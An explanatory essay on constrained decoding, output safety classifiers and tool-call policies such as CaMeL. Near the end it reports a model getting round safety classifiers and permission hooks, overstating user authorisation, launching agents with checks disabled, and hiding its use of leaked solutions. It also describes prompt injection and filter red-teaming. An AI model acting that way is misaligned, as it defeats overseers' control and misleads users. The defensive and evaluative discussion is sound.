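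Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much depending on the filter raises the failure rate. If the filter were unavailable on 1% of trips, the policy trained with the filter alone would fail on $0.99 \times 1.2 + 0.01 \times 61.3 = 1.8\%$ of trips, and the policy trained with the extra reward term on $0.99 \times 1.0 + 0.01 \times 7.3 = 1.1\%$. If it were unavailable on 10% of trips, the figures would be 7.2% and 1.6%. Since the two policies do about equally well while the filter works, teaching the policy the rule is worthwhile even for a designer who plans to keep the filter.

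## How does constrained decoding change what a language model writes, and what does it cost?

At each step of generation, constrained decoding masks the tokens that a rule forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest, much as action masking does with an agent's actions. Every text the language model finishes then follows the rule, even if the model would rarely follow it without the constraint.

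### How the decoder decides what to forbid

The rule applies to the finished text, but the decoder must accept or reject each token before the text is complete. It allows a token only if the text so far plus that token could still become valid. A finite automaton, which is a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them, can check simple patterns such as a date in the form 2026-12. After "2026", its state permits only a hyphen. JSON and most programming languages allow brackets nested to any depth, so their rules form a context-free grammar. The decoder then needs a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack of the brackets still open.

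Tokens often don't match the grammar's units. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language for formulas, whose operators include `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. After the model writes "(bv", the parser, which reads whole operators, has processed only the opening bracket. The lexer, which reads single characters, has already narrowed the operator to those three. The decoder therefore allows "a", "l" or "o" next, but not "x".

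This bookkeeping can be slow if the rule keeps changing. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, built a decoder for a programming language in which the permitted tokens also depend on which variables exist and their types. With this decoder, the model produced 7.6 tokens a second, compared with 18.9 without constraints. With a fixed grammar, the slowdown can be negligible. In Özgü and colleagues' tests, a model took 3.0 seconds per output with masking and 3.4 seconds without.

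### Rules about format and rules about conduct

Constrained decoding is mostly used to enforce a format. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) lists JSON for other software to read, SQL database queries, and program code that must parse. A valid format lets the receiving program read the text, but the content can still be false or harmful, such as a JSON instruction to delete every file.

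Constrained decoding can also restrict a system's actions if the permitted set excludes some of them. Suppose a shop's assistant issues refunds through a tool call, and the grammar allows only amounts up to £50. No single call can then exceed £50, even if a customer persuades the model to refund more. This works like an action shield and has the same weakness, because the model can still issue ten refunds of £50.

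Li, Rahili and Zhao's decoder, an intermediate case, writes scripts for a video game while people are playing, so nobody can check the code first. The language has no null references, and the game stops any "while" loop after 100 rounds. With these and similar restrictions, they prove that every script the decoder finishes will run to the end without crashing, though the spell it describes may still be boring.

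Lists of banned words are a weaker kind of conduct rule. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but restricted the decoder to substitutes such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, and the smallest model's fell from 81.6% to 76.0%. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for content filtering, because the models still mostly conveyed the right judgement. But the result is also a reason to doubt word lists as a safety measure, because a model that can express a harmless meaning in other words can probably do the same with a harmful one. The researchers supplied the substitutes, so the test doesn't show how easily a model would find its own.

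### Why masking differs from conditioning

Masking token by token gives a different result from conditioning the finished text on the rule. Özgü and colleagues show this with an example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues. A model writes five-bit strings and gives each of the 32 strings a probability of 1/32. The rule permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so conditioning gives each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17.

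With masking, the first bit can be 0 or 1, because either can lead to a valid string. The model therefore starts with 0 half the time. The mask then blocks every 1, so the output must be 00000, which has a probability of 1/2. If the model starts with 1, every continuation is valid and the mask has no effect. Each of those 16 strings keeps its original probability of 1/32.

The 15 forbidden strings all start with 0. Masking moves their combined probability of 15/32 to the only valid string that starts with 0, much as clamping changed all the delivery van's illegal speeds to 80 km/h. Conditioning spreads that probability across all 17 valid strings. The masked distribution is 1.39 nats from the original, while the conditioned one is 0.63 nats away, the smallest distance possible for any distribution that obeys the rule.

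The general formula shows where the difference comes from. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$. Rescaling divides the chosen token's probability by $Z_t$, so a valid text $y$ with $T$ tokens has the masked probability

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}.$$

Conditioning would divide every valid text's probability by the same number, $p(C)$, which is 17/32 in the example. Masking instead divides it by the product, over all steps, of the total probability of the permitted tokens, and this product can differ between texts. In the example, it is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other valid string.

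The same thing happens in real programming tasks. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete code that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave a probability of 57.4% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has. It gave 19.2% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which exists but does something else. The mask allowed the opening token "matrix" because some valid names begin with it. After "matrix_", the model gave 99.6% to "rank", but the mask blocked that token, and nearly all of its probability passed to "power". As a result, `matrix_power` ended up with 57.7%, although the model had originally given the correct function about 96 times as much probability.

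Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a cheaper method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* proves that a broad class of these systems still draws from the masked distribution. This matters most when a program uses the model's probabilities as confidence scores. A program that drew 100 bit strings and counted them would report about 50% confidence in 00000, even though the model gave that string no higher probability than any other.

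### Correcting the distortion

The exact remedy is to weight each permitted token by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid text. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains. If $c(x)$ is the chance for a partial text $x$, the next token $t$ should have a probability proportional to

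$$p(t \mid x)\; c(xt),$$

where $xt$ is the text with $t$ added. In the example, $c$ is 1/16 after a leading 0 and 1 after a leading 1. The two weights are 1/32 and 16/32, so the first bit is 0 with probability 1/17, as it should be.

Computing $c$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually impractical. Park and colleagues' sampler, ASAp, initially treats every unexplored continuation as valid. When it reaches forbidden tokens, it subtracts their probability from its estimates, and it uses the corrected estimates in later attempts at the same task. Correcting the estimates can take many attempts. When Özgü and colleagues stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar, it was on average further from the conditioned distribution than plain masking, and it had taken more than five times as long per sample. On a full SQL grammar, a single sample took about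 84 minutes.

Li and colleagues' method, AdapTrack, uses the information at once by going back to change earlier tokens. Suppose it has drawn a leading 0 in the bit-string task. It finds that half the probability after this 0 is forbidden, which lowers the correct probability of a leading 0 from 1/2 to 1/3. It therefore keeps the 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise switches to 1. The later bits lower this probability to 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17, so AdapTrack keeps the 0 with probabilities 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The 0 survives all four checks with probability 2/17, and multiplying by the initial 1/2 gives exactly 1/17.

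Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack preserves the relative probabilities of the texts it has explored. They tested it on a task designed to provoke the problem, using 419 functions from an old version of the TensorFlow library that newer versions offer only under longer names. Nothing in the code indicated the version, but the mask contained the list of valid names. For the newer version, the model DeepSeek Coder wrote the right name at its first attempt in 6.0% of cases without constraints, 11.0% with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from the code-sharing site GitHub, another model, Qwen2.5 Coder, went from 21.7% without constraints to 35.6% with masking and 49.3% with AdapTrack. On HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, masking lowered its score from 65.4% to 64.2%, while AdapTrack raised it to 69.2%. AdapTrack needed more computation, running the model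 20% to 60% more often than masking did in the TensorFlow tests.

Özgü and colleagues avoid backtracking by predicting $c$ from information the decoder already has. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 texts from the unconstrained model and recorded the state of the parser and lexer at every token. They then trained a small statistical model to predict, from these states and the next token, whether the finished text would be valid. The decoder multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction. Training takes at most five minutes.

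They measured the KL divergence between the conditioned distribution and each method's output. Over 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, the simpler of their two full versions averaged 0.04, compared with 0.16 for masking, and did better than masking on 12 of them. It was also slightly faster than masking, at 2.5 seconds per text, probably because it avoided long detours that masking would have forced. For SQL, it improved on masking for three of four queries but did worse on the fourth, the only one to combine several tables, with a divergence of 0.38 instead of 0.25.

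### Training the model for the grammar

Restoring the model's own preferences among valid texts helps only if those preferences are good. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the preferences instead. One task is to translate English into glosses, which are written labels for signs in a sign language. In one example, the model gave "THE" an 82% probability as the first token. No gloss is just "THE", so the grammar forced the model to complete the irrelevant gloss "THEREFORE-DESC".

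GrammarRL trains the model by reinforcement learning while the mask is on, without needing correct answers to learn from. For each input, the model writes several valid outputs. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output on how probable it is given the input, and on how well the copy could reconstruct the input from it. Training makes outputs with higher combined scores more likely.

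Tuccio and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama model on glosses, on classifying scientific abstracts, and on extracting names from sentences. GrammarRL beat ordinary masked decoding in all nine combinations of model and task, by 1.0 to 22.8 points on a 100-point scale, with an average of 9.8. They trained each configuration only once, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Beam search, which follows several partial texts and keeps the most probable, did better than GrammarRL at extracting names, but it needs about three times as much computation for every output. Training GrammarRL takes roughly 5 to 18 hours on one high-end processor, and developers have to repeat it whenever the grammar changes.

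The experiments also show that training can push a model towards outputs that are permitted but wrong. In the name task, the grammar always accepts an empty field. The smallest model originally left blank 8.6% of the fields that should have contained a name. When Tuccio and colleagues trained it only on how probable its outputs were, this rose to 23.7%. Training only on reconstruction cut the blanks to 2.1% but gave a lower overall score, probably because the model filled fields with wrong names. A mixture that gave reconstruction a quarter of the weight left 7.9% blank and scored highest.

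### Does masking damage reasoning?

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON structure than when they could reason freely. Researchers have since disagreed about why. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* attributes the drop to how masking changes the model's distribution, while Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the prompts.

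Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that a narrow grammar can limit what a model can compute. If the question is whether a one-way street network contains a route from one place to another, and the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer with its first token. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and earlier work showed that a circuit of fixed depth can do the same computation. No such circuit can solve the route problem for networks of every size, unless two classes of problems that most experts believe to be different are equal.

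This limit disappears if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer, because the model can write down intermediate results and read them back. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any step-by-step algorithm, there is a model that can carry it out this way, using one token per step. Their limit applies only to grammars with finitely many possible outputs, so it doesn't cover a JSON object with a free-text "reason" field.

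Their practical method, also called CRANE, applies the mask only between two markers that the model writes around a formula. They tested nine models on mathematical word problems whose answers are formulas. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 29% with the mask on throughout, 29% with free reasoning and no mask, and 38% with CRANE. CRANE did best for all nine models. Compared with answering directly, with neither reasoning nor a mask, constant masking lowered only one model's score, by one point. So the constantly masked models scored lower than with CRANE mostly because they had no room to reason.

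Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the prompt and the required format the same and changing only the mask. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve the tasks and one to extract answers from other models' reasoning. They distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces a structure such as JSON but allows any text as the answer. A validity constraint also excludes answers that can't be right, for example by allowing only whole numbers from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint dictates part of the reasoning itself.

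One task was to join the last letters of four names, so the validity constraint required exactly four letters. In the JSON version, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In the free version, it reasoned in ordinary text and then answered in JSON, and the mask applied only to the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | JSON: no mask | JSON: format | JSON: format and validity | Free: no mask | Free: format | Free: format and validity |
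|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 60.9 | 61.6 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 88.8 |
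| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 63.4 |

The mask never lowered a score. The largest gain from validity constraints was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama3-8B with free reasoning. Some of these gains came from correcting copying errors. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", which the four-letter rule changed to "oyaa".

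Most models did better when they reasoned freely than when they reasoned in JSON, even with the same constraints on the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, eight of nine models also scored 0.5 to 12.4 points higher with free reasoning, and the ninth scored the same either way.

Llama3-8B scored zero in JSON without a mask, but that score is weak evidence about its reasoning, because none of its unmasked JSON was readable on a harder version of the task with eight names. For SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, the loss came from having to reason in JSON and not from the mask. On the harder version, 97.6% of SmolLM3-3B's unmasked JSON was readable, but none of its answers were right. It also got none right with the mask, but got 14.4% right with free reasoning and no mask. Qwen3-4B, whose JSON was always readable, got 15.3% right in JSON without a mask, 15.8% with the format mask,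 and 22.4% with free reasoning.

This settles the dispute about the cause fairly well for these tasks, but a developer who requires JSON from the first token will still see the drop in performance that Tam and colleagues measured. The simplest way to avoid it is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the answer.

### What the no-harm proof covers

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't make a correct answer $y^*$ less likely if the mask permits it. Its masked probability is $p(y^*)$ divided by a product of numbers that are at most 1, so it is at least $p(y^*)$, and higher if the mask removes any probability at any step.

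The bit strings show that the distribution can still be badly distorted. Masking raises the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 1/2 and leaves every other valid string at 1/32, so no valid string becomes less likely. But 00000 is now 16 times as likely as 10110, when the two were equally likely before. If 10110 is the correct answer, the model produces it on average once in 32 attempts, with or without the mask. Conditioning would raise this to once in 17.

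The proof's comparison depends on counting invalid answers as wrong. The unmasked model writes a valid string in only 17 of 32 attempts, but one in 17 of those valid strings is the correct answer, 10110. With the mask, every string is valid, but only one in 32 is correct. For a user who can discard invalid outputs and try again, masking nearly halves the accuracy of the answers they keep.

Nguyen and colleagues scored strictly, treating JSON as unreadable if the model put it inside a code block. Models often do this, and ordinary software can easily remove the block. On GSM8K, only 0.2% of Gemma2-9B's unmasked JSON counted as readable and its score was zero, compared with 86.7% under the mask. A more forgiving parser might have removed much of that gap. Nguyen and colleagues reply that if developers accept code blocks, the grammar should permit them too, or the mask will remove correct answers.

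The proof also assumes that the mask permits the correct answer. That's easy to ensure in a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but harder in programming. Li and colleagues used a mask meant to allow only programs without type errors. On a set of basic programming problems, it lowered StarCoder2's score from 56.7% to 52.1%. They attribute the drop to flaws in the type checker, because a sound mask would have left a correct first-choice program unchanged.

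The proof applies only to a mask on the answer, with the model's reasoning held fixed, so it doesn't contradict Banerjee and colleagues, whose narrow grammar leaves no room for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues agree that a mask that changes the reasoning can help or hurt. They forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which helped or made little difference in most cases. But on the 2026 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 62.2% to 55.6%. Scores there varied by several points between runs, so some of this drop may be chance.

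### Texts that never end

A mask ensures that the text can always be completed, but the model may still fail to complete it. Inside a JSON text field, for example, the mask nearly always permits another word. If the model never gives much probability to the closing quotation mark, it can keep writing until it reaches the length limit, leaving the JSON cut off and invalid.

In 80 runs, Li, Rahili and Zhao's game-script decoder failed only by exceeding the 1,500-token limit, which typically meant that the model was repeating itself indefinitely. Without the mask, models failed for other reasons, such as using variables that didn't exist. Li, Rahili and Zhao attribute the repetition to the distortion. The model gets the rule slightly wrong, the mask forces it to write something it would hardly ever have written, and it then has no good way to continue.

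Cut-off texts may also explain why masked JSON wasn't always readable in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. On the eight-name task, with the format mask on and a limit of 600 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B produced readable JSON in 93.8% of cases.

### When the model can't decline to answer

A permitted set can also exclude the best response. Nguyen and colleagues' validity constraints required a number from 0 to 999 or a string of exactly four letters, so a model that couldn't solve the problem had to guess. This did no harm in their tests, because every question had an answer and a wrong guess scored no worse than admitting it didn't know.

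In ordinary use, constrained decoding can hide the fact that a model is guessing. Suppose a hospital uses a model to copy blood groups from scanned records into a form that accepts only the eight standard groups. One scan is illegible, and the model gives a probability of 92% to "unknown", 3% to "O positive" and 5% to the other groups together. The mask removes "unknown", which leaves "O positive" as the most probable option at 37.5%. If the program picks the most probable option, the form will say "O positive", and nothing in it will distinguish this guess from a clear reading.

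A format rule can also prevent a refusal that the model would otherwise have given. If a user asks for something dangerous and the output must start with a curly bracket, the model can't reply with a plain "I can't help with that". It may be able to refuse inside a text field, but not if every field is a number or a choice from a list.

Developers can add "unknown" or "declined" to the permitted answers, though the blank fields in Tuccio and colleagues' experiment show that a model can learn to overuse such an option. Developers can also monitor the permitted probability $Z_t$, which the decoder already computes. In the hospital example, $Z_t$ is only 8%, low enough for the program to send the record to a person instead of filling in the form.

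## What do output filters on deployed language models stop, and at what price?

A grammar can force a reply to be valid JSON, but it can't express a rule such as "don't help anyone build a chemical weapon", because whether a text breaks that rule depends on its meaning. Developers of chat services therefore enforce such rules with output filters. These usually rely on a classifier, a second neural network that estimates how likely a text is to break the rule. The filter blocks the text if the estimate is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones.

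### Checking text after or during generation

The simplest filter checks the reply once it is finished. It can use the whole text, but the user sees nothing until the check is done. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 12 seconds to write a 600-token reply. Most chat services show the text as the model writes it, so their filters score the text at the same time and cut the reply off if the score gets too high, though the user has already seen everything before the cut.

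Streaming makes classification harder. The filter checks the same reply many times, so false alarms add up. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, the filter would cut off about 6% of harmless 600-token replies. Training is also harder because the labels describe whole conversations. If two replies opened with the same paragraph on the history of chemistry and only one went on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the classifier towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

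Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, deal with both problems in a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the language model's own activations. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe's raw score is $W^{\top}\psi_t + b$, where training sets the weights $W$ and the number $b$. A positive score means "probably harmful". They average the score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't stop a reply. Writing $\bar z_t$ for this average, they weight the error at each position during training by

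$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

with $\tau = 1$ in their experiments. In the dangerous reply, nearly all the weight falls on the passages that already score as harmful, so the probe pays almost no penalty for scoring the chemistry paragraph as harmless. In the harmless reply, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight and therefore a large penalty. This suits streaming, where one alarm ends the reply. In their tests, the probe missed the most harmful exchanges when it had neither modification and the fewest when it had both.

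### Drawing again or refusing

When a filter blocks a finished reply, the program can throw it away and draw another until one passes. As Kim and colleagues showed, this gives exactly the conditioned distribution, which token masking doesn't. Let $p(C)$ be the probability that a reply passes. The user receives a particular permitted reply $y$ on attempt $k$ if the first $k-1$ attempts fail and the next one produces $y$. Adding up over all attempts gives

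$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \big(1-p(C)\big)^{k-1}\, p(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(C)}.$$

A program that regenerates a reply until one passes the filter needs an average of $1/p(C)$ attempts, where $p(C)$ is the probability that a reply passes. If only 1% of replies pass, that means generating an average of 60,000 tokens to get one 600-token reply. A developer can limit the number of attempts, but with a limit of ten, all ten attempts would fail about 90% of the time.

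Most services send a fixed refusal instead, which takes one attempt but moves all the blocked probability to the refusal. Suppose 90% of the model's replies pass the filter and the refusal already had a probability of 1%. Its probability rises to 11%, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is $0.11 \ln 11$, or 0.26 nats. Conditioning the original distribution on passing the filter would give a divergence of only 0.105 nats.

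The choice matters more when the filter makes mistakes. Suppose the model answers a certain request harmfully 90% of the time, and the filter misses 5% of harmful replies and blocks 1% of harmless ones. With a fixed refusal, a harmful reply reaches the user $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$ of the time. With resampling, each attempt has a 4.5% chance of letting a harmful reply through and a 9.9% chance of letting a harmless one through. Otherwise the program tries again. So $4.5/14.4$, or 31%, of the replies that users finally receive are harmful. (This assumes that the filter's errors are independent from one draft to the next.)

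Resampling draws new outputs until one passes the filter. Unless the filter is perfect, the outputs that pass are not exactly the ones that follow the rule. Resampling therefore suits rules that a program can check exactly, such as a word limit. When the content is dangerous and the classifier is fallible, a refusal is much safer.

### What it costs to run a classifier

Anthropic trains its filters from a "constitution", a written set of rules for which content to allow or block. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the reply as it streamed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the added computation by counting tokens. The request classifier processes the request and generates one token, while the reply classifier processes the reply and outputs a score directly, without generating any tokens. According to Cunningham and colleagues,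 this version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use widely.

Their first change was to check each reply together with the request, since a reply can look harmless on its own. This raised the compute required by half. To reduce it, they used a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and a better one checks only what the first flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 method for detecting objects in images.

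If the two stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first flags a fraction $f$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

In the first cascade, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $f$ was about 10%, so the total compute was 0.43 of $c_2$, 77% of it from the first stage. The newest version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe adds almost no compute because it reads activations that the language model has to compute anyway. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe flags 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 of $c_2$, one eighth of the previous figure. The cascade's weakness is that the second stage can't catch anything the first stage misses.

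Determined users sometimes get past filters. Cunningham and colleagues had people try, and counted the serious failures, meaning cases where a single approach drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The table compares four designs, with their own implementation of the 2025 design in the first row.

| Filter | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
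|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well explained. If the 2025 design in the first row also added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the newest design would add less than 1%. The safety improvement is less certain. Testers found one serious failure of the newest filter in about 198,000 queries. At the previous cascade's rate they would have found 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, which is better evidence of progress. However, the models behind the filters, the questions and the testers' rewards varied between tests.

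The older design in the first row already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% doesn't come mainly from the new architecture either.

### Most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests is harmful. Harmless requests are so common that even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,500.

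The filter is still worth having if stopping one harmful reply matters more than avoiding the roughly 105 wrongful refusals that come with it. That is plausible for instructions for a chemical weapon, but much less so for mild rudeness.

Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refused requests per million. If 95 of those were harmful, the other 405 would be mistakes, and about one refusal in five would be correct. The true share of correct refusals depends on how many harmful requests the service receives.

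An average over all traffic also hides which users the filters affect most. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to make harmful ones less likely to get through. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable launched with a margin so wide that it blocked nearly all biology questions, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

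Fable passes blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In August 2026 a retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, so that people could ask about their lab results or a school topic. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The filter may therefore divert most of a toxicologist's work, even if the average fallback rate is low.

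Anthropic again changed what it blocks in the next release, in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. Fable now helps find weaknesses in source code, which is mostly useful to defenders, but not in compiled programs, where the skill is more useful to attackers. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described a single model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for the less restricted version.

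### Rules for an agent's tool calls

An agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable. "Send the contract to this address" is harmless as text, but the action may be harmful, depending on the contract and the address. Agents also read emails and web pages, where a stranger may have planted instructions for them to follow, an attack called prompt injection. A tool-call rule guards against such attacks by checking the action before it runs.

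CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, bases this check on where each piece of information came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's two language models, a privileged one that writes a plan from the user's request alone and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text but can't use tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Ana's address in the inbox and send her the contract. The privileged model plans three steps: search the inbox, extract the address and send the contract. The quarantined model extracts the address, and a program called an interpreter stores it and carries out the plan. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns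 "allow" or "deny". A planted instruction can't add a step to the plan. At worst, it makes the quarantined model return a stranger's address, in which case a suitable policy denies the call because the stranger isn't among the contract's permitted readers.

This protection works even if nobody recognises the attack, which is a big advantage over a classifier, but it depends on correct labels and policies. If the policy lets anyone read the contract, the email goes out. A false value that breaks no policy, such as the wrong time for a meeting, also gets through.

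*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits what a program can access. A sandbox that permits email permits every email, including one that leaks data, whereas CaMeL checks each email. CaMeL also treats the language model as a black box, so companies can use it even if they can't inspect or change the model's weights.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections with "comparable task performance". The design probably reduces performance more on tasks where the plan depends on what the agent reads. If a user says "do everything on the list in Ana's email", the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email, and CaMeL is designed to prevent the agent from following instructions in emails.

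CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over several calls, just as a grammar that caps each refund can miss a large total. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, the notation that designers of action shields use for rules about sequences of events. The combination lets software check a plan before it runs, and it also covers liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens.

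Coding agents have similar checks, known as permission hooks, which approve or refuse a command before it runs, but only if the command passes through them. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started further agents with their permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, a rate that could still mean up to 100 cases per million. A hook that the agent can switch off is a weak safeguard, so the check should run somewhere the agent can't change.

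### Small error rates and long tasks

False blocks matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent takes many steps to complete one task. If a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each step, independently of the others, a 50-step task has a 61% chance of running without interruption. If the chance of a false block is 0.05% per step, that figure rises to 97.5%.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, have identical weights, so comparing them gives a direct measurement of the filter's effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long engineering and science tasks, Mythos completed 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The software developer paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. On these figures, the filter prevented Fable from completing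 about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The gap is only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Most users, though, were never offered the unfiltered model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the June release, argues that someone who gets the weaker model on 5% of requests should compare that with getting it on all of them. The Terminal-Bench results give this some support, since Opus 5 scored 52.3%, slightly below the filtered Fable 5.1. The argument is weakest for people whose work often triggers the filter. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, the older model that handles requests when the filter is triggered.

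### Filtering leaves the model unchanged

Critics object that a filter checks the surface of a text and doesn't change the model's tendencies. The model's abilities certainly remain. In a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. A filter blocks Fable's users from using this ability, but only while Anthropic runs the model on its own computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can run the model without the filter.

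Output filters also miss some misconduct because the text shows no sign of it. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose files contained the solution. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. The code it submitted could be correct and harmless, with nothing in it that a classifier for dangerous content is meant to block. A developer would have to train the model to be more open about its sources or compare its final message with a record of what it did.

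When Anthropic tested the whole system with filters and fallbacks switched on, behaviour became slightly worse on several measures because some of the fallback models were less well aligned. The system switched to these models because they were less able to give dangerous help.

The newest filters include probes, which use the model's activations as well as its words. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores overlapped less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's worked better than using either alone. But detecting harmful replies more reliably doesn't make the model less likely to write them.

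Developers can test and replace a filter separately from the model, which is the best reply to the objection. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because of a weakness in its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. The August update to the biology filter reduced false alarms. Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts, retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. Training the model itself to refuse more or less often would have changed the weights it uses for everything else, so Anthropic would have had to recheck its other abilities.

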